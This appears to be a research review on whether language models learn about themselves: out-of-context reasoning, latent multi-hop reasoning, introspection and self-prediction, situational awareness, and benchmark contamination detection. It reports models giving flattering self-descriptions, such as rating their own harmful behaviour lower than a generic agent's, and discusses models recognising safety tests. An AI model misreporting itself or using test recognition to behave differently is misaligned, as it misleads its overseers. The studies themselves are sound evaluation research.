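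Treutlein and colleagues considered what happens when developers remove dangerous information from training data but leave hints scattered across other documents. A model might piece the information together from those hints. They thought their results were too brittle for this to be a danger with 2024 models, but expected the ability to grow with model size. For the same reason, researchers measuring learning speed may not be able to establish that a rule was new to a model just by searching its training data for the rule.

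### A simpler explanation

An online commenter on *Connecting the Dots* proposed a more modest account of its results than a model collecting clues and drawing a conclusion. GPT-3.5 could already discuss a function such as "subtract 176" before fine-tuning, so the commenter reasoned that it must have had some internal representation of it. On this account, fine-tuning on examples of an unknown function f only had to connect the name "f" to that representation, and the ability to describe or reverse the function came from pretraining. One of the researchers agreed that such explanations were possible, but pointed out that learning to predict the outputs did not automatically make a model able to state the rule.

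In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this account inside Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They repeated the city and function tests, and another in which a model trained to make risky or safe choices could then describe its own tendency. In each case they fine-tuned the model by adding a small set of weights to a single layer, then examined what those weights did.

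At each token, the added weights contribute a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state. Wang and colleagues compared the vectors from a training example with those from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that almost all lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had in effect taught the model to add one fixed direction, which researchers call a steering vector.

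Two experiments tested this. The first extracted the common direction and added it to the original model, which partly reproduced the effect, though less reliably than full fine-tuning. The second trained a single vector directly, without the extra weights. This worked as well as fine-tuning or better on the city, function and risk tasks. For the model trained to choose safely, the ten words closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions had no such readable meaning.

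Wang and colleagues conclude that the original model already represents the relevant concept, and that fine-tuning pushes the model towards it. Everything that depends on the concept then changes together. This explains how training on distances can affect an answer about food without the model writing down, or even separately computing, that the city is Paris. For the city and function tasks, the vector took effect only at the random name, so the same model could have learned a different concept for each name.

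The explanation is weaker where the right behaviour depends on more than a name. In one task, the model was trained to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then asked whether it had such a trigger. A fixed vector was enough to produce the behaviour, which surprised the researchers. But neither the vector nor ordinary fine-tuning enabled the model to report the trigger accurately, so the test can't show what mechanism a successful report would need. The results also come from one model and depend on how it was trained. Fine-tuning every layer had almost no effect on the city and function tasks.

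The study did not test Pangolin, Axolotl or learning speed. If the mechanism applies to them, reading about Axolotl might strengthen a direction for "words that begin with vowels". The model would then learn faster from later examples without inferring anything about its identity. Imran and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which the behaviour activates the description and the description activates the name because the model represents them close together. The alternative they consider is that the model reasons in two steps, first inferring the rule from the examples and then the chatbot from the rule.

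They suggest questions that could distinguish a model that only associates the behaviour with the name from one that reasons in steps. The first should be able to answer "What is your name?" but might fail on "Are you named after an amphibian?" or "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?" The second could answer all three, but to do so without writing the steps down it would need an ability that researchers have also measured separately.

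### Combining facts without writing the steps

Berglund and colleagues included a version of the Pangolin test that required two new facts. Some training documents said that a fictitious company, Latent AI, made Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt named only the company. The best model scored 9 per cent across the chatbots, about half the 17 per cent that GPT-3 scored when the prompt named the chatbot and training included no examples.

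*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that they could not have memorised the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was invented and the other came from pretraining. For example, a model newly taught that an imaginary person lives in Lima might be able to say which country she lives in. It would probably fail if the city were also imaginary and the model had learned its country in fine-tuning. Pangolin fits this pattern, because the model had to combine one new fact with a language it already knew.

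Newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have memorised the combinations, and gave each type of question enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score under 5 per cent.

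| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four facts. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent with two facts and 18 per cent with three. The numbers contain no information about the question, but the model processes them before it answers, which may let it do more computation. The instruction about extra space may also encourage the model to try harder, but in a related test on Claude Opus 4.5, changing how the prompt described the numbers made almost no difference.

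Gemini 3 Pro's results are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if it came with any reasoning, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the software reporting it.

Retrieving each fact seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the questions with two or three steps and more than 75 per cent of those with four. With the tables, it only had to match an entry in one to an entry in the next. Models were also better at adding up several separate facts than at using each fact to find the next, so the difficulty does not depend only on the number of facts.

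In an informal comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at combining learned facts. The comparison used 24 questions, most of them newly invented, and ran each at least 20 times with written reasoning turned off. One question required the model to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was always right when the question named the city, Belgrade. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent when the question instead described Belgrade by its position on the Danube, to 62 per cent when it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20 per cent when it also described Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored 30, 0, 4 and 0 per cent on the same four versions.

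In the comparison, Astra's limit is roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's is two or three. One proposed reason is that Astra runs information through some of its layers repeatedly, which would give it several chances to look up a fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence, but this doesn't explain the mechanism.

All these questions concern facts learned in pretraining, usually from many documents. They don't show whether Astra could combine two facts learned separately in a short round of fine-tuning, which GPT-4o failed to do. The Axolotl experiment also used GPT-4o. If newer models can combine facts learned this way, descriptions scattered through their training data may speed up later learning more than that experiment suggests. Researchers could test this by splitting Axolotl's description in two, so that one set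 of documents links the name to a fictitious company and another links the company to the vowel rule. They could then train the model on the behaviour and compare it with a control first trained on the same documents with the companies shuffled. If the first model learned faster and could also name Axolotl, familiarity with the rule would not be enough to explain the result.

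## Whether models learn about themselves faster than about others

The Axolotl experiment tested what a model could learn about an invented chatbot. A model can also know facts about itself, such as which company trained it or how it tends to answer. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, a static benchmark of more than 13,000 questions for testing such knowledge. A set of teaching slides, *The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) for LLMs* (2025), lists 16 tasks in seven categories.

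| Aspect | Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Facts | Answer questions about what it is |
| Self-knowledge | Influence | Judge how it can and cannot affect the world |
| Self-knowledge | Introspection | Predict its own behaviour |
| Inference | Stages | Tell whether a text comes from training, testing or real use |
| Inference | Self-recognition | Pick out text that it wrote |
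| Action | Identity leverage | Follow instructions that depend on what it is |
| Action | Anti-imitation | Avoid simply imitating its training text |

All 16 models tested on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024 did better than chance. Claude 3 Opus scored highest but was far below a human baseline on some tasks. In *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* (Laine and colleagues, 2023), which used a smaller version, only the most capable models beat chance. All these models are now several generations old. UK Government BEIS's *SAD*, a version for automated testing, includes only 5 of the 16 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones.

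The scores don't show how a model acquired its self-knowledge. Chat models did better on the dataset than the base models they were made from, although no better on tests of general knowledge. Their fine-tuning may have included information about what they were, or it may have made them better at observing themselves. In the 2023 version, stating in the prompt that the model was a language model raised scores on the influence questions by 9 to 21 percentage points. Those models evidently already had some of the relevant facts but had not applied them to themselves.

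### Predicting one's own answers

An experimenter can learn more by controlling what two models are taught. Binder and colleagues gave a model ordinary prompts, such as a list of animals to continue, and recorded one property of each answer, such as its second letter. They then fine-tuned the model to predict that property from the prompt, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model's answers. Both models then predicted the first model's answers on six sets of prompts they had not seen in training, without being allowed to write out any reasoning.

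Before training on self-prediction, models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. With 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Binder and colleagues report that a shortage of training examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score at predicting Llama. If so, more data of the same kind would not have closed the gap, and slower learning alone can't explain it.

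They also changed a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without training it further on prediction. Its predictions shifted to match its new behaviour. A memorised description of the old behaviour would have become less accurate.

The simplest explanation is self-simulation. To predict whether its answer to a number puzzle would be even, Llama can work out the answer internally and check whether it is even. GPT-4o can't run Llama's computation, so it has to rely on patterns in the examples. This gives Llama an advantage over an equally informed outsider, but it doesn't require any stored information about Llama. Self-simulation also fits the finding that models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, which they can't produce in a single internal step.

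### Learning a behaviour and learning to report it

Binder's models were trained to answer questions about themselves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that models can sometimes describe a behaviour they learned from examples, even if nobody described it to them. For example, a model trained to make risky choices could describe that tendency, in a test that Wang, Engels and colleagues later repeated.

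Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version in *Me, Myself, and π*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that its answers would have particular first or second words, chosen at random from a list of 50. This training also made the model better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. They suggest that the model had learned to connect its new answers with questions about those answers.

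The two can also develop at very different speeds. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious people, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each person's hidden preferences were random weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data contained only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

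| Correlation between | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights implied by the model's choices and the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The weights the model reported and those implied by its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

By the earlier checkpoint, the model had learned most of the behaviour but could hardly report it. Someone who tested it only then would have concluded that it had little knowledge of how it was choosing. Smaller Qwen models eventually made choices about as well as the largest one, but never learned to report the weights behind those choices accurately.

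The delay may have occurred because the model could not access the information it needed to report. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40. They suggest that the information has to be in an early enough layer for later layers to put it into words. But a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to report accurately without a delay, and Qwen3-32B's reports did not go through the same early slump when it could reason before answering.

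### Learning to explain internal features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared learning curves directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to explain features, which are directions in a model's internal state that become active on particular kinds of text, such as the names of cities. They took features of Llama-3.1-8B that already had written descriptions, inserted each feature's vector into a model's input where a word would normally go, and trained the model to produce the description.

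Li and colleagues trained Llama to explain its own features and Qwen3-8B to explain Llama's. They also tried nearest neighbours, which gives each new feature the description of the most similar feature in the training data. Another language model rated how well the descriptions of unseen features matched the existing descriptions. A second measure was how well the descriptions predicted where each feature would be active. They also applied this second measure to Llama's complete internal state and to the difference between two states.

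The table shows each model's final score out of 100 and the share of that score it had reached after training on 0.8 per cent of the data.

| Measure | Llama, final score | Llama, share at 0.8% | Qwen, final score | Qwen, share at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with existing descriptions | 76.2 | 71% | 70.3 | 35% |
| Predicting activity, unseen features | 45.1 | 80% | 40.6 | 24% |
| Predicting activity, complete states | 49.7 | 89% | 21.1 | 46% |
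| Predicting activity, differences between states | 32.0 | 81% | 12.3 | 66% |

With little data, Llama got much closer to its final scores than Qwen did, and its final scores were also higher. On complete states, Llama had already reached about 44 points when Qwen had about 10. With 0.8 per cent of the data, Llama did roughly as well as nearest neighbours did with all of it, which is why Li and colleagues call self-explanation about a hundred times more data-efficient than nearest neighbours. That 0.8 per cent is still about 32,000 examples, with 1,024 features for each of 31 layers.

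Much of Llama's lead was probably there before training, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a model learns about itself faster than an outsider does. Li and colleagues also asked an untrained Llama to define its own features, trying five settings for each and keeping the best result. It scored 40, 36, 43 and 21 on the four measures. The scores for Llama trained on 0.8 per cent of the data work out at about 54, 36, 44 and 26. On the second and third measures, the trained model was hardly better than the untrained one, so its early lead there reflects a high starting level more than fast learning.

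### Translation and family resemblance

Unlike Llama, Qwen also had to learn to translate vectors from Llama's internal state into the form that Qwen uses. Li and colleagues gave Qwen a separate translation for each of Llama's layers, and each began as random numbers. Both models' vectors have 4,096 entries, so each translation has about 16.8 million values to adjust. With 0.8 per cent of the data, Qwen had only 1,024 examples from which to learn these values. Its slow start may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly it could learn what Llama's features mean.

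A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, also had to translate the smaller Llama's vectors. It scored 12.6 on complete states when its translation started from random numbers and 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained the translation on ordinary text, so the translation matters a lot. The smaller model itself still scored much higher, at 49.7, either because the larger model's translation remained imperfect or because the smaller model had some further advantage.

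Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B practically as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, with final scores of 77.0, 44.6, 49.3 and 32.4. Llama-3-8B is a slightly earlier model with the same design and very similar training, and the two models' internal states are almost identical by the study's measures. In another comparison, the version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to follow instructions explained Gemma-2-9B's features better than Gemma-2-9B did, scoring 57.1 to 43.5.

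Li and colleagues recognise that similarity between models predicts how well one explains the other, and they count this as part of what they call privileged access. That is reasonable if the term only means reading an internal state without translation, which a near-identical model could also do. But under that definition, the advantage doesn't depend on the model having information about itself in particular. They did not publish a learning curve for the sister model, so we don't know whether it learned as fast.

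The translation problem doesn't affect another of their tests, because the models read only text. The models received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B" and had to predict whether and how a given model's answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right.

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
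|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 63.8% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. If Qwen had just been better at this kind of task, it would have been better at predicting Llama too. This result is better evidence of privileged access than the learning curves for features. It doesn't show that either model learned about itself faster, though, because Li and colleagues give only the final scores. Self-simulation could again explain the advantage, since a model can work out how it would answer the question without the hint.

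### A wider test without a self-advantage

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, compared the same pair of models on a much wider range of behaviour and found no self-advantage. They used another AI model to look for unexpected behaviour, mostly in real user conversations, and to test its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b".

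Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. They trained one copy each of Qwen and Llama on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, and another copy of each on examples about Llama. Llama predicted new examples about Qwen as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. All four trained copies came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's behaviour and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. Much of what the trained models learned may therefore have been how to identify likely causes of the behaviour in a conversation.

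It is unclear why this result differs from that of Li and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, and note that Binder's team, using different models, did not find it in the hint setting either. They also suggest that with such varied behaviour, a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before internal information could give it an advantage. With hints, a model needs little data to learn this.

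If the second suggestion is right, a model learning about itself would at first improve at the same rate as an outsider and pull ahead only later. A test of early learning speed could then miss privileged access altogether. In the feature experiment, by contrast, Llama's lead was generally largest with little data. Karvonen and colleagues compared the models at only one amount of data, so their result can't show whether the self-advantage was absent or just hadn't appeared yet.

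### How much of a self-report is about the model

Similarity between models may also explain self-advantages that appear without special training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared models' statements about language with their internal predictions, controlling for how similar different models' predictions were. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, that similarity largely explained why a model's statements seemed to match its own predictions best. For example, if two models make the same predictions about 95 of 100 sentences, each one's statements will describe the other almost as well as itself. If each is compared only with a very different model, both will appear to have special self-knowledge.

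Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether a model's description of itself includes anything that isn't true of AI assistants in general. They measured the behaviour of nine models from six companies in nine evaluations, and ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning. In one evaluation, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each school or university subject. The model then predicted these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

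| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each on itself, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about AI agents in general matched its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself did, and other models' statements about themselves matched that behaviour better than its own statements did. The one clear effect of naming the model in the question was to make the answers more flattering. When given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

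In some evaluations, there was little for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in a test of general capability was specific to one model. In tests of whether AI agents follow a company's rules, that share was up to about 97 per cent, so the lack of a self-advantage there is more informative.

They also tested directly whether models learn more readily from information about themselves. When they showed each model a record of its own behaviour in other conditions, the correlation rose to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Sonnet's greater ability may explain some of that difference. But the models also used their own records no better than another model's, which is harder to reconcile with a special ability to learn about themselves.

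These results don't necessarily contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who asked models about single answers. A model computes a single answer when it reads the prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of that answer. A rate across hundreds of conversations isn't computed in any one of them, so the model needs a stored summary of its behaviour to report it, and little in ordinary training would lead it to form one.

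Fine-tuning a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that models trained on their own records partly described themselves as they were before the training. An outsider learning about a fixed model doesn't have this problem, so the comparison may be biased against self-knowledge. In a preliminary test, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its self-predictions did not improve.

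### Learning about an internal state from examples

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined learning curves from examples in a prompt. In an earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama-3.1-8B's internal state as it read them. When they put labelled examples in the model's prompt, it learned to predict the labels of new sentences, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its own state.

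Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on as many examples as Llama received, giving it only the vectors for the input words before Llama processed them. The classifier's learning curve matched or exceeded Llama's, so a program with no access to Llama's later computation could learn about Llama's internal state at least as fast as Llama could.

In one version of the experiment, the labels came from a direction in Llama's internal state that tracked whether a sentence described something unethical. They also replaced this direction with an arbitrary one, so that the labels still depended on Llama's internal state but no longer on an obvious feature of the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label, so it had apparently learned the original task from the meaning of the sentences.

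Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access would not be enough to establish introspection in the strong sense, which would require a model to have an internal representation about one of its other representations. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain internal values exceed a threshold. The message could be reliably true and depend on information that outsiders lack, but the rule doesn't monitor the state as such.

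Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in tests where a researcher adds a vector for some concept to a model's internal state and asks whether the model notices. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could often report the change, but they also frequently reported one when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether it came from their internal state or the prompt.

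### Self-models without introspection

One reply to these critics is that a model can have a self-model without introspecting, because it may have learned about itself the way it learns about anything else. Singh and colleagues criticize claims of strong introspection but accept that a model could meet a weaker definition by drawing inferences about itself. They mention an earlier version of the hidden-preferences experiment, whose researchers noted that the model might be retrieving stored self-knowledge instead of observing its decisions as it made them. That would count against introspection, but the model would still have a self-model, because a self-model is stored self-knowledge.

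In self-simulation, a model predicts its answer by computing it. This uses something outsiders lack, but the model need not hold any information about itself. Binder's result could therefore show privileged access without a self-model, while Betley's could show a self-model without privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar's results are a more serious challenge to the idea that models have self-models, because a description that fits every AI assistant equally well is little evidence that a model has information about itself in particular.

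Naphade and colleagues found some positive evidence without training models to predict themselves. They tested about ten models on tasks such as predicting the fifth word of their own response, and on average the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But the other models had seen no examples of the behaviour of the model they were predicting. Binder's experiment was a stricter test because the other models had seen such examples.

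Evidence from inside models is more promising. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* built 32 pairs of models that made choices equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. It estimated how much each part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports. These two sets of contributions were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the less accurate ones, with 0.08. When the study kept only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts for the same effect. This suggests that their choices and reports had a common cause inside the model. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is unfounded.

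### What a faster curve would have to survive

To use a faster learning curve as evidence of a self-model, an experimenter would have to show that the model improved faster from the same data, not just that it started higher. Two models should each learn about themselves and about each other, as in the hint test, with accuracy measured at many amounts of data. If both models needed fewer examples to reach the same accuracy about themselves, simply being a better learner could not explain either model's advantage. If the examples are not text, the outside model should finish learning to translate them before the comparison begins.

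The comparison also needs a sister model and a classifier that sees only the input. If the sister learned about the target as quickly as the target did, similar models would share the advantage, and if the classifier did, the advantage would come from the input. The experimenter would also have to keep remeasuring the target's behaviour during training, because a model learning about itself may be changing the behaviour it has to predict. No published experiment combines all these controls. The feature curves lack the most important ones, and the hint test and Karvonen's study don't report learning curves.

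To rule out self-simulation, researchers need to ask questions that a model can't answer by computing one response, such as how often it gives in to objections across many subjects. For a fair comparison, the outsider would need the same records of the model's past behaviour. So far, models have done worst on this kind of question. If a model learned such rates about itself faster than its sister model and a capable outsider did, the most likely explanation would be that it had stored information about its own behaviour.

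A model that could predict its own behaviour would still be far short of situational awareness. Self-prediction is only one of the seven categories in Laine and colleagues' dataset, and when Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves, the models did no better on related tasks that involved self-awareness or coordinating with copies of themselves. A model also doesn't need a detailed self-model to recognise a safety test, because the wording of the test may be enough. Self-prediction also doesn't provide the self-locating knowledge that Berglund and colleagues' strict definition requires. Llama could predict all its own answers without knowing that it is the Llama its developers' documents describe.

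## Memorised material and recognised tests

A model can also know something about a test before taking it, such as the answers, the usual form of the questions, or the fact that it is a test. Suppose two models take a 100-question test on a new rule, with two possible answers to each question, and one of them has memorised 40 of the answers. With no examples, both guess the answers they haven't memorised, so the clean model scores 50 per cent and the contaminated one 70. After ten examples, both get 90 per cent of the unmemorised answers right, so they score 90 and 94.

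The two models learned the rule equally well, but the clean model gained 40 points and the contaminated one gained 24, so the contaminated model looks slower if speed is measured by slope. It looks faster if speed is measured by the number of examples needed to reach 70 per cent, because it needed none. An experimenter who could identify the 40 memorised questions could remove them and get two identical curves. This correction assumes leaked questions help a model only with those same questions.

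### Copies, paraphrases and familiar formats

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for leaked questions. When Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked ten leading models, none had disclosed its training data. Olmo 3 is an exception, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all the data its developers used after pretraining and a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining text. They found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported Olmo 3's score. (The developers have since fixed the error.)

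They also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test question but would teach a model how to solve it. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing. A search program picked out the training items closest in meaning to each question, and one of Google's Gemini models judged whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP question had at least one duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the harder problems in CodeForces.

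The CodeForces figure is less certain because the judge checked up to 500 candidates per problem. Even if it wrongly matched only one candidate in a thousand, it would wrongly mark about 39 per cent of problems as duplicated. A second model rechecked the matches to reduce such errors. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40 per cent of the closest matches were duplicates. Developers' usual filters look for shared strings of text. No single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9 per cent for CodeForces and 0.6 per cent for MBPP.

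To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of questions about mysteries and other stories that take several steps of reasoning to answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning material | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
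| None | – | 66 | – | 46 |
| Exact copies | 88 | 87 | 63 | 49 |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88 | 86–88 | 55 | 54 |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | – | 65–69 | – | 49 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had not trained on as on those it had. Removing the leaked questions from the test would therefore not remove the advantage. The model had learned how to handle this type of question, although part of the gain may come from training on a stronger model's worked answers. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic and in one version lowered the score by almost 9 points, so the effect varies a lot between tests.

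Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of a test but not to related tests. The evidence that the MuSR gain was shallow is weak, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test, a set of detective stories, before and after. The MBPP duplicates raised accuracy on another programming test from 55 to 67 per cent, which looks more like a general improvement.

They also tried a more realistic proportion of duplicates, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworked MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the untouched half than copies trained without the duplicates. After five passes, Qwen3.5-9B was already 12.6 points ahead, while Olmo 3 had no lead. Part of Olmo 3's later lead came from a decline in the score of the copy trained without duplicates. The proportion of duplicates was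 still high, at 5 per cent of the training examples, because every question in one half of the test had duplicates at once.

### Memorisation that written reasoning hides

Without the training data, researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. Many methods look for memorised wording, so they fail when the text is paraphrased. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tested Qwen2.5-Math on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions that the model's developers had used in training. Given the first 40 per cent of a problem and 16 attempts, the model reached the right answer for 39 per cent of the original problems but only 19 per cent of reworded ones.

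Their own method makes the model answer immediately, with no chance to reason first, and compares its accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on altered ones that require the same steps. One original problem describes a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch and asks for the average number of pages per book, which is 160. The altered version has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270 and having memorised the original answer doesn't help. The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent.

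| Version of the problems | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 37 |
| Reworded, same numbers | 43 | 30 |
| Reworded, new numbers | 31 | 20 |

Most of the advantage remained when the problems were reworded, but not when their numbers were changed. Because the new numbers might have made the problems harder to solve without written working, Lan and colleagues ran the same comparison on GSM1K, a set of school problems published after both models were trained. Changing the numbers made no significant difference there, which supports memorisation as the explanation for the advantage on MATH.

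When the models could write out their reasoning first, they did equally well on the original and altered problems. The memorisation was still there, but the ordinary score didn't show it. On a learning curve, memorisation would show mainly as a higher starting level when the experimenter forbids written reasoning. Experimenters often forbid it to stop a model from working out an answer step by step, as in the tests of self-prediction and of combining facts, but this also makes memorised answers count for more.

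Detection is unreliable even without deliberate rewording. Fu and colleagues found that several methods for detecting whether a model had seen a particular text did little better than guessing on pretraining data. They suggest that models may learn what a body of text is like without memorising each item. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ten detection methods became much less effective after further reinforcement learning, and that most were close to guessing when the contamination occurred in the final stage of training.

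### CoDeC, a detector based on learning

If models learn what a dataset is like more than its individual items, a detector might do better by testing the dataset as a whole. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, do this by checking whether a model still has anything to learn from it. Their method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), has four steps:

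1. Give the model one text from the dataset and record the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of the first one, and record the average for the same tokens again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. The difference, Δ, is negative if the extra text made the model less confident.
4. Repeat this for every text, and calculate

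CoDeC score = (number of texts with Δ < 0) ÷ (number of texts).

In effect, CoDeC measures a learning curve at zero and one examples and records only whether confidence rises or falls. If confidence falls for 7 of 10 texts, the score is 70 per cent, even if the seven falls are tiny and the three rises are large.

If a model has not seen a dataset, extra text from it usually raises the model's confidence by showing the dataset's style, vocabulary and structure. Zawalski and colleagues compare this with a mathematician who has never seen an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. One problem would teach them a good deal, such as that every stated assumption matters, but someone who had worked through all the past problems would learn nothing from another. If the model has memorised the dataset's texts, an unrelated text can also lower its confidence by disturbing the memorised sequence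 of words.

Prompting serves here as a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute. In one comparison, adding texts to the prompt changed the model's confidence in almost the same way as fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate. Zawalski and colleagues therefore interpret a low score to mean that the model has plenty left to learn from the dataset. A small gain from examples is then evidence of earlier exposure, the opposite of inferring exposure from fast relearning.

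CoDeC was tested on 13 models whose developers had published the training data. If one seen and one unseen dataset are picked at random, the seen one has the higher CoDeC score 99.9 per cent of the time. On this measure, called AUC, random guessing would score 50 per cent, and three established methods scored 76, 79 and 90 per cent.

The result may overstate how well the method works, because the seen and unseen datasets also differed in other ways. Many of the seen datasets were broad collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were uniform sets of test questions or parts of a single book. An extra text helps the model more when all the texts are alike, whether or not the model has seen them. Zawalski and colleagues found that a dataset's diversity was somewhat related to its score, but not enough to explain the pattern.

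A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because it compares scores on the same dataset. Fine-tuning a model on any of the datasets raised that dataset's score above 90 per cent. During the pretraining of OLMo 7B, scores started near 50 per cent for every dataset, because an untrained model's confidence moves at random, and had separated by step 10,000 of 477,000. These are heavy exposures, though, and a small test that appeared once among trillions of tokens might leave a much weaker trace.

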